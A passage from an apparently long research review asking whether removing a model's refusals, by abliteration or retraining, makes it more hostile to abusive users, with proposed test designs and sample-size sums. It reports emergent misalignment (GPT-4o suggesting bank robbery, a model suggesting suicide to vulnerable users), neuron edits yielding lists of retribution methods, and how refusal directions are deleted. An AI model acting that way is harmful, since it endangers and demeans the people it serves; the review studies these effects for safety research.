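The best evidence that abliteration affects unrelated behaviour comes from a simulated investment fund. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models play a research director who bets each week on whether a share will rise or fall. Two original models and their abliterated versions each bet on 60 Warsaw Stock Exchange shares over 18 weeks. Each model made every decision five times from the same analysts' reports, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. The original models never refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove in this task.

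The models also had to state their confidence and write one sentence arguing against their own decision. The table shows how each abliterated model differed from its original.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
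| Words of uncertainty per 100 | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Both abliterated models were more optimistic than their originals, in falling markets as well as rising ones. None of the four models could predict the market, so the optimism did not reflect skill. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data but chose the list of uncertainty words afterwards, so the vocabulary result is less secure.

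The fourth premise resembles a popular idea about uncensored models that Fafuła rejects and calls the disinhibition account. On this account, removing refusals releases opinions and impulses that safety tuning had held back. Fafuła's first objection is that the original models were not refusing to say anything about shares, so there was no suppressed answer to release. The second is that losing inhibitions should make a model more confident, whichever family it belongs to, but confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma.

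The second reason, the opposite movements in confidence, is the stronger one. Safety tuning could teach a model to hedge without refusing, so the drop in words of uncertainty in both families is roughly what disinhibition would predict. Disinhibition explains the changes in confidence less easily. Gemma's average confidence barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16 to 30 percent. The same kind of edit seems to disturb each model differently, depending on what overlaps with its refusal direction.

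If removing refusals disinhibits a model, every uncensored model should be ruder than its original. Accidental side effects could instead make some models ruder, make others more polite and leave the rest unchanged. Testing a single pair of models could therefore mislead us about the others.

Decisions about shares are weak evidence about which of these would happen with insults. Nobody insulted the research director, and the models filled in a form instead of holding a conversation. The experiment used one role, one language (Polish) and abliterated models from a single maker. Fafuła also suggests that the optimism could be part of a general shift towards positivity or agreeableness. A more agreeable model might soothe an angry user or agree with the user's insults, but neither reply would be hostile. The experiment does undermine the claim that abliteration only removes refusals, so abliteration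 could also affect civility.

### Faulty copies that looked like side effects

Fafuła nearly published two false findings, and either kind of error could spoil a test of hostility. The first came from quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. A pilot study used different quantization software for the original and abliterated models, and the abliterated one appeared to have lost the ability to express doubt. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed models, abliterated Gemma's stated confidence was lower than the original's. The pilot had also exaggerated how inconsistent the decisions were. Five attempts at the same decision disagreed 45 percent of the time in the pilot, but only 5 to 9 percent with the uncompressed models.

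The second error involved the chat template, the format that marks where each message begins and who wrote it. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template, which wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and turned its line breaks into visible symbols. As a result, the two models received different instructions. Fafuła discarded all of those results and reran the abliterated model with the original model's template.

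In a test with abusive users, a garbled system prompt might weaken an instruction to be patient, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the model's rudeness to the missing refusals. A template that blurred the boundary between speakers could distort the results more. If it isn't clear which side wrote the last insult, the model may continue in the user's voice, and its reply would look like perfect mirroring.

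These errors are especially likely in casual comparisons. The survey by 10a Labs found that people who run uncensored models at home mostly use repackaged, compressed copies. If they compare such a copy with the original on a company's website, they are also comparing different compression levels, system prompts and perhaps templates.

### Where aggression sits inside a model

Researchers can also look for hostility directly in a model's activations and compare it with refusal. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) describes a model that had to respond, with or without hostility, to meeting a member of another group at work, in a café or in a park. Subtracting the average activation for non-hostile responses from the average for hostile ones gave a hostility direction. Shifting the model's activations along this direction in new situations made its responses more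 hostile, and shifting them the opposite way made its responses less hostile.

The researchers found this direction without using any refusals, which suggests that a model can represent hostility separately from refusal. They did not measure how much it overlaps with the refusal direction. Measuring the overlap would be an easy test of the fourth premise, since it requires only the two directions from the same model. It could also show, before abliteration, which models are likely to become ruder.

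Earlier research found that tuning can suppress toxic output without removing a model's ability to produce it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2, a small early language model, before and after preference tuning to reduce toxic text. Some of the model's weights promote toxic words when active, and tuning hardly changed them. The tuned model avoided toxic output through many tiny changes elsewhere.

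This fits the third premise, because something was holding toxic language back. It also makes the fourth premise look plausible, since that restraint might be easy to remove. But *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that the explanation was incomplete. Quieting the neurons (the small units that make up a layer) most closely associated with toxicity accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of the improvement, depending on the model. The rest came from more widespread changes, which a single deletion would be less likely to undo. The tuning also targeted toxic wording, not compliance with dangerous requests, so the restraint it created may have nothing to do with refusal.

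In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) reported that changing a small share of neurons could make tuned models much more aggressive. They identified neurons whose activity differed greatly between aggressive and friendly text, then either silenced them or held them at their typical level for aggressive text. The table shows the highest rate of aggressive replies they obtained from each model.

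| Model | Unaltered | Highest rate after changing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1% | 5% |

Silencing the neurons raised Qwen's rate to 36 percent, while activating them raised it to about 29 percent. These figures therefore don't show that a few neurons simply produce hostility and that safety measures barely contain it, because silencing the neurons should then have lowered the rate. One possible explanation is that the neurons also help the model recognize aggression, and that a model that fails to recognize a violent request will not refuse it.

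How Lee and colleagues measured aggression supports this. They asked 75 questions, such as how to carry out "the most painful retribution against an adversary", and counted a reply as aggressive if it gave harmful ideas. After the change, Qwen answered that kind of question with an orderly list of ten methods, from lawsuits to assassination. The answer was dangerous but possibly quite courteous. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether the models still refused, and gives little evidence about whether they would insult the person asking.

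A few questions did call for anger, and the unaltered models sometimes produced it. When told to express its inner anger as fully as possible, Llama, with its neurons unchanged and its refusals intact, wrote in capital letters that it was sick of "being treated like a toy". As with the parking disputes, though, the model was responding to a request for hostility.

### Retraining changes more than refusals

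Retraining can change a model's character even when the new examples have nothing to do with character. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

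To find out what had changed, they broke activations down into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text. The feature that most controlled the misbehaviour was usually active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Several others involved sarcasm, and one was active on scathing reviews. Strengthening the toxic persona in the ordinary GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in a misaligned model restored much of that model's good behaviour.

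Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. The model then also picks up those characters' other habits. This is the most plausible way for retraining to make a model hostile, because a character who gives malicious advice is probably also rude.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models retrained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak characters became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. After retraining, between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

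Here refusal and something close to civility declined together, as the fourth premise would predict. But the same harmful training data caused both declines, so the result does not show that one caused the other. To test whether losing refusal also reduces empathy, researchers would have to suppress only the refusal features and check whether the empathy features became less active too.

A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse comes closer to that test. Wang and colleagues report that its developers filtered refusals out of its training examples and then rewarded it for answering every query. It scored 7 percent on their measure of misalignment because of failures in a few narrow areas, including a very serious one in which it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. It showed no general malice on the other questions, so a model can apparently go without refusal training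 and keep most of its good character. Their evaluation did not include abusive users, however, and a model that never learnt to refuse may differ from one that learnt and then lost the ability.

A model without refusal training may still be easier to misalign later. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, reasoning models without refusal training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. When they instead trained GPT-4o on examples of bad answers, refusal training made no meaningful difference.

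The examples used for retraining therefore matter. When good and bad examples were mixed, misalignment appeared once the bad share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent. The toxic persona was noticeably more active at only 5 percent, before tests showed any misbehaviour. Someone retraining a model to comply could shift it towards a nastier character without noticing if the dataset contains a few spiteful replies.

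The form of the training examples matters too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A small set of rude replies written as the assistant's responses might therefore affect a model's tone more than a larger set of angry forum threads.

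Retraining can also reverse the damage. A few hundred examples of good code or good health advice restored most of the good behaviour of a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. An uncensored model retrained on polite, compliant answers could end up as civil as the original model.

### What each kind of edit predicts for mirroring

The formula for lost civility predicts how abliteration changes the gain $d$. Suppose civility and refusal have an overlap of 0.2, and a polite question about a crashing program extends 1 unit along the refusal direction while an abusive one extends 4. Deleting the direction would reduce civility by 0.2 for the polite question and 0.8 for the abusive one. The model would become slightly ruder to everyone and considerably ruder to abusive users, so both the constant $c$ and the gain $d$ would rise.

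If the two messages activate refusal equally, the loss is the same for both, and only the constant rises. That could easily happen, because both messages make the same harmless request for help with the code. If the overlap is zero, neither changes. The overlap could also be negative, in which case deletion would make the model more civil. Claude's "angry" vector was active while it refused harmful requests, so deleting the refusal direction may also remove some indignation.

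Neither factor has yet been measured for abusive messages. Since refusal seems largely separate from the recognition of harm, and the side effects vary between models, abliteration will most likely change mirroring only slightly, increasing it in some models and reducing it in others. Llama 3.1 is more likely than OLMo 3 to show a noticeable increase, because its refusal direction encodes more than refusal. A fair test would include a third version of the model with a random direction of the same size deleted, as Reblitz-Richardson did for moral judgement, to show whether any deletion would have the same effect.

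The effect of retraining should depend on the replies in the new examples. If they help with every request in a friendly tone, the model should stay civil, though it may become less likely to set boundaries or leave. If they are malicious or contemptuous whatever the user says, the model should become ruder to everybody, which raises the constant. The gain should rise most if the examples answer polite messages politely and insults with insults, because only those examples train the model to mirror.

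## Tests of uncensored models in hostile exchanges

No known study has compared how a model and its uncensored version respond to provocation from the same user, so the argument's conclusion remains untested. Researchers have put uncensored models into hostile conversations for other reasons, usually to simulate forum users who could be rude.

### The closest before-and-after comparison

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, compared Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat with a version retrained on uncensored conversations. They told both to be harmless and paired each with a copy of the uncensored model whose answers they forced to begin with "Sure, here is". The two models in each pair answered a question such as "What is the meanest prank to do to someone else?", then twice read each other's answers and revised their own. A classifier estimated how likely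 each answer was to be offensive. The table gives the average scores of the model in each pair that was told to be harmless.

| Model told to be harmless | First answer | After one exchange | After two | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.279 | 0.347 | 0.358 | +0.079 |
| Uncensored | 0.352 | 0.428 | 0.406 | +0.054 |

The uncensored version was more offensive than the original before it had read anything from its partner, so retraining seems to have raised the constant $c$. But its score then rose less than the original's, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Neither conversation escalated. The harmful partner's score fell from 0.62 to about 0.43 in both, so the two speakers' scores converged and their average fell.

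These conversations are weak evidence about hostility because nobody in them insulted the models. Zeng and colleagues treat insulting an assistant and asking it for harmful text as distinct behaviours, and the questions here only asked for harmful text. A cheerful list of cruel pranks, for example, could score as offensive without attacking the user.

The partner may not have caused the increase. When Chern and colleagues paired the original model with a milder partner, the base version of Llama 2, the original model's score rose by 0.086, slightly more than with the harmful partner. If the model had been following its partner, its score should have changed less with the milder one. Perhaps being asked to revise an answer was enough to raise the score. Testing a pair of harmless Llama models would have shown whether this was so, but the published results don't include such a pair. On Perspective,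 Google's toxicity classifier, both versions scored about 0.08 at the start and at the end.

One pair, two copies of text-davinci-003, did escalate. This older OpenAI model is not uncensored, but its safety tuning is weaker than that of its successors. The score of the copy with a neutral prompt rose from 0.198 to 0.671, and that of the copy with a harmful prompt rose from 0.672 to 0.826. When two uncensored Llamas with harmful prompts talked to each other, both scores fell from 0.62 to between 0.52 and 0.53. Chern and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model may have kept some of its safety tuning, or that the chat format may have kept its answers under better control.

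### Hostility passing from a comment to its reply

In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) built a simulated social network called COSMOS to compare ways of moderating abuse. An uncensored version of SOLAR, a model with about 10 billion parameters, played 30 users with different ages, politics and personalities. At each of 50 steps, every user either wrote a post or replied to someone else's message. For each reply, the model received the message it was answering and the post that opened the thread.

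Over five simulations with an uncensored model, the toxicity of a reply had a correlation of 0.39 with the toxicity of the message it answered. The researchers' prompt partly called for this apparent mirroring. It told each simulated user to decide whether to use toxic language "based on your personality and the context of the thread", so a model that follows the prompt will be ruder in a rude thread.

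Fidone and colleagues tried two other prompts before choosing that one. The table shows how often the model's output scored above 0.6 for toxicity with each prompt.

| What the prompt said about toxic language | Toxic output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% |
| The user may use it | 27.43% |
| The user should decide from personality and context | 8.12% |

They chose the last prompt because its mix of toxic and civil messages was closest to that of real Reddit comments. The 0.03 percent figure is the most informative for the argument about uncensored models, though. This model had lost its refusals and was playing users who included some very disagreeable people, yet it was almost never toxic until the prompt mentioned toxicity. Fidone and colleagues conclude that it was still biased towards safe language. The researchers filled in these trial prompts at random, so many may have contained no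 hostile message to answer, and the model might have been more toxic if someone had persistently provoked it.

The correlation also has causes other than mirroring. Half the topics were contentious, such as abortion and gun control, and half were neutral, such as food and travel. A post about abortion and its reply can both be heated because of the subject. Comparing each reply with a message from a different thread on the same topic would show how much of the 0.39 correlation is due to the topic.

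Some hostile replies agreed with the message they answered. In one example thread, a user posts an obscene rant against women's rights, and another answers "I couldn't agree more" before adding insults about feminism. Both messages would raise the correlation, and the toxicity scores do not distinguish this reply from one that attacks the author of the rant.

In another simulation, Fidone and colleagues put the five most toxic users together with the least toxic one for 250 steps. Toxicity rose markedly, even for the least toxic user. The rise among the other five is more striking, because users picked for extreme scores would normally score a little less extremely the second time. However, the researchers ran this simulation only once, with the same instruction to take the thread into account.

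COSMOS could provide much better evidence than a correlation. It runs each simulation twice, with and without moderation, and fixes the random choices so that a user who reads the same text writes the same reply. In one example, a user receives a warning about an abusive post and later writes a milder comment. A second user, who has had no warning, then answers that comment more mildly too. Only the text the second user read had changed, so that change must have caused the milder answer. The researchers could calculate the gain by dividing the change in the reply's hostility by the change in the message's, then average it over every such pair. With the prompt that doesn't mention toxic language, this average would be a fair measure of mirroring in this model.

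Safety-tuned models also mirror hostility in simulated forums, so even a clean measurement of mirroring in an uncensored model would not show that removing refusals caused it. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of discussions that differed only in whether the first user to reply was told to be hostile or constructive. The prompts for the other users just described an engaged user. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all the users and could see the whole thread, the hostile first reply raised the average toxicity of later replies by 0.27. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which saw only a running summary and the message it was answering, the increase was 0.13.

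These tuned models still had their refusals intact, and nobody had asked them to calibrate their language. But they were playing forum users, and a tuned model that becomes rude in that role may stay polite as an assistant. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama to prefer the replies from the civil discussions, which cut the effect from 0.13 to 0.06. Tuning can therefore reduce this kind of mirroring even when it doesn't target refusals.

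*@GrokSet* (2026) found that in real social media threads, Grok was generally robust against direct abuse but occasionally adopted the style of users who wrote aggressive slang or profanity. In the replies the researchers inspected, it never complied with a direct request for something dangerous, such as bomb-making instructions. A model can therefore become less civil while still refusing dangerous requests. The argument about uncensored models depends on a different claim, that removing a model's refusals also makes it less civil.

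Retraining a model to drop its refusals makes it write more insults when someone instructs it to harass a person, but in that case the model is following instructions rather than mirroring a user's hostility.

### Whether threads become more hostile

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues looked for escalation within threads. They simulated the technology section of Voat, a defunct Reddit-like forum, with the uncensored model Dolphin Mistral 24B playing all the users. They ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared them with 30 real periods of the same length. The table gives the average toxicity scores.

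| Type of message | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| All messages | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The users simulated with an uncensored model were nearly four times as toxic as real users in their opening posts, which don't reply to anyone on the forum, and slightly less toxic than real users in their comments. If mirroring had been the main source of their hostility, the excess should have appeared in the comments. The pattern looks more like a high constant $c$ than a high gain. The lack of refusals may also have contributed little to it, since Tomašević and colleagues attribute it to the invented characters, the prompts for opening posts and the choice of news links.

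Comments were more toxic than opening posts, but later comments were no more toxic than earlier ones. The difference between posts and comments accounted for the whole correlation of 0.122 between a message's toxicity and its depth in the thread. To test for escalation, the researchers shuffled the depths of the comments while keeping opening posts separate. The shuffled data gave correlations between 0.121 and 0.127, so the real figure was no higher than expected if comment order made no difference (p = 0.896).

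But this simulation could hardly have produced escalation. Threads averaged only 2.5 messages, including the opening post. Users had no memory of earlier quarrels and saw at most three previous messages when replying. The researchers had also set toxicity to "Absolutely No" for 80 percent of users, "No" for 15 percent and "Moderately" for 5 percent. Those settings and the rest of the character descriptions mattered a lot. In separate ten-day runs, which were much more toxic to begin with, using neutral characters cut average toxicity by 47 percent.

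The same users did converge in wording. Their messages were most predictable from the message just before and less so from earlier ones, until the similarity levelled off at the three-message limit. An uncensored model can therefore adopt a thread's wording without becoming increasingly hostile, which is another reason to test the argument's first two premises separately.

The three-message limit may have affected hostility as much as wording. In the GPT-4o mini discussions, the last message in the chain had an average toxicity of 0.017 when each speaker saw only the message it was answering, and 0.143 when speakers saw the whole thread. Hostility passed from one message to the next nearly died out, as expected when the gain is below 1, but the original hostile message kept influencing speakers as long as they could read it. An assistant in a long chat can likewise still read the user's earlier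 insults.

Tomašević and colleagues propose rerunning the simulation on the same forum with different models, including uncensored and ordinary tuned ones. This would be a real advance if each uncensored model were derived from the tuned model it is compared with. The simulation would still only show how models play forum users, so a separate test would be needed to show how they respond when someone attacks them as assistants.

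### Six versions of one model

A fair test would compare one tuned model with five related models, each chosen to rule out a different explanation for a rude reply.

| Version | How researchers make it | What more hostility than the original would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Abliterated | Delete the refusal direction | Civility partly depended on that direction |
| Random edit | Delete a random direction of equal size | Any edit of this size damages civility |
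| Retrained to comply | Train on replies that never refuse | Civility went with the refusals, or the new replies had a ruder tone |
| Retrained on ordinary tasks | Train on the same amount of harmless data | Any retraining can damage civility |
| Base model | Use the model as it was before post-training | Post-training holds hostility back |

The argument would have the best support if the abliterated model attacked abusive users more than the original did, while the model with the random edit behaved like the original. If both edited models became ruder, the cause would be general damage to the model. If only the base model were ruder, the third premise would hold but the fourth would fail, because post-training would be restraining hostility in some way that removing refusal doesn't affect.

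The version retrained on ordinary tasks is needed because harmless-looking data can make a model threaten people. Ye and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on 96 prompts that ranged from everyday requests to open conflict with the user, and it threatened nobody. They then found more than 500 datasets of about 150 examples each that, when used for retraining, made the model threaten someone in at least three replies. The researchers were searching for side effects, so these datasets don't show how often ordinary retraining leads to threats. Some of the effects also disappeared when they trained on the same data again. A fair test would therefore need several separately trained copies of each retrained model.

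People were bullying and sexually harassing chatbots well before large language models existed, and Guey and colleagues cite research on this from 2008. By 2021, researchers had collected about 70,000 messages from conversations in which people tried to provoke language models into being offensive. Chern and colleagues used this dataset to train their classifier. *Why So Toxic?* found that chatbots of that period often answered toxic messages with toxic replies. However, comparing a base model with the tuned model made from it allows a much closer comparison than setting old chatbots against new ones.

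The effects of abliteration vary widely between models, so researchers should first check that the uncensored versions refuse less and repeat the whole test on several model families.

### Provokers and prompts

Guey and colleagues' five-message scripts are a good starting point for a fixed provoker, but they always become harsher. Researchers would need three scripts for each task: one that stays civil, one that stays equally abusive throughout, and one that escalates. Comparing the civil and steadily abusive scripts would give the gain, and the steadily abusive script would also show whether the model's hostility builds up over the exchange.

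The scripts should never ask for an insult or for other toxic text, since an uncensored model would comply more often than its original.

Testing whether a quarrel would escalate also requires a provoker that responds to the assistant. Another language model can play this part. The attacker in Takács's simulations stayed abusive although the assistants were nearly always polite, so a fixed script would have worked almost as well. A better prompt would describe a user who is irritated by a crashing program, calms down when treated well, and gets angrier when insulted. Researchers could then estimate both the provoker's gain and the assistant's from the same conversations. A smaller set of conversations with human volunteers would show whether the simulated user overreacts.

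Wang and colleagues' paired design would be useful for testing refusal removal. They kept the opening post, the order of speakers and the random choices the same within each pair of discussions, so only the first speaker's instructions differed. In a test of refusal removal, only the assistant's weights would differ. With a live provoker, the conversations would soon diverge, but that is part of what researchers want to measure.

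Everything else that reaches the model has to be identical across versions, token for token. A faulty chat template can change the text even when two configuration files contain the same system prompt, as happened with the abliterated Gemma. Researchers should therefore save the final prompt sent to each version and compare these prompts automatically. They should also store all the weights at the same precision and give every version the same ability to end a conversation.

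Base models have not learnt the chat format. One solution is to run the whole test a second time on every version, using a plain transcript with the speakers' names, and to begin each reply with the same few neutral words. The software must then stop the base model before it starts writing the user's next message.

The system prompt should not mention toxic language. In COSMOS, a line or two about it raised the rate of toxic output from almost nothing to 8 or 27 percent, an increase that could easily obscure the effect of removing refusals.

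The software also shouldn't shorten a long conversation by summarizing its earlier turns. Wang and colleagues found that a summary could pass a toxicity check and still make later replies more hostile, for example by describing a discussion as heated. If each version's conversation were summarized separately, the versions would differ in the context they received as well as in their weights.

### Separating attacks from echoes

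People should label the replies without knowing which version wrote them. The most important label is for explicit attacks on the user. Implied insults need a separate label because tuned models may use sarcasm more than swearing, as ChatGPT did in the parking disputes. Removing refusals could then replace sarcasm with swearing without making the model more hostile overall. Labelers should also separate attacks on the user from echoes and from insults aimed at a third person or at the assistant itself.

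A reply can both echo an insult and return it, so labelers have to see the user's messages and may need to give a reply more than one label. At least two people should label each reply so that the researchers can report how often the labelers agree.

Toxicity scores could help select replies for people to read, but they are a poor final measure, even for replies that contain no quotations. *ShareChat* (2025), which covers real conversations with chatbots, compares two toxicity classifiers and finds that they diverge depending on whether a user or a model wrote the text, probably because they are calibrated differently for the two styles of writing. Abliteration can also change a model's style, so a classifier might mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in hostility that labelers would not find.

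### How many conversations the test needs

Hostile replies from assistants are rare, so a small test could easily miss a real difference. Suppose the original attacks the user in 2 percent of conversations and the uncensored version in 6 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of conversations per model is

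$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [\,p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. With rates of 0.02 and 0.06, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0564)}{0.0016} \approx 370$$

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Five replies from one conversation do not count as five independent observations, because a model that has insulted the user once is more likely to do so again. Each conversation should contribute a single result, such as whether it contains any attack on the user.

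Conversations that use the same script are not fully independent either, since some scripts are more provoking than others. If researchers run each script ten times per model, and results from the same script have a correlation of 0.1, they must multiply the number by

$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.1 = 1.9$$

That makes about 710 conversations per model, or 71 scripts with ten runs each. This is somewhat more than needed if every version faces the same scripts, because a script that provokes one version will often provoke the others, so part of the variation cancels out when the versions are compared.

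The table shows how the number grows with more demanding questions. The row on mirroring is based on the assumption that both versions attack civil users in 0.5 percent of conversations.

| Comparison | Independent conversations | With ten per script |
|---|---|---|
| 2% against 6% | 370 per model | 710 per model |
| 2% against 6%, for five versions against the original | 555 per model | 1,050 per model |
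| 2% against 4% | 1,140 per model | 2,160 per model |
| Whether abuse raises hostility more in one version (2% against 6% with abuse) | 420 per model with civil users, 420 with abusive ones | 800 and 800 |

Comparing five versions with the original increases the chance of a false positive, so the calculation uses a 1 percent significance level for each comparison. The test in the mirroring row requires civil conversations as well as abusive ones, to distinguish a higher gain (a stronger response to the user's hostility) from general rudeness.

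Existing tests are far smaller. Guey and colleagues ran 48 abusive conversations per model, which was enough to show large differences in how often assistants withdrew. But if the original model attacked the user 2 percent of the time, a test of that size would reliably detect an increase only if the uncensored version's rate reached about 19 percent.

Writing new scripts is a better use of researchers' time than repeating the same few. If runs of the same script have a correlation of 0.1, eight scripts can never provide more information than 80 independent conversations, however many times researchers run them.
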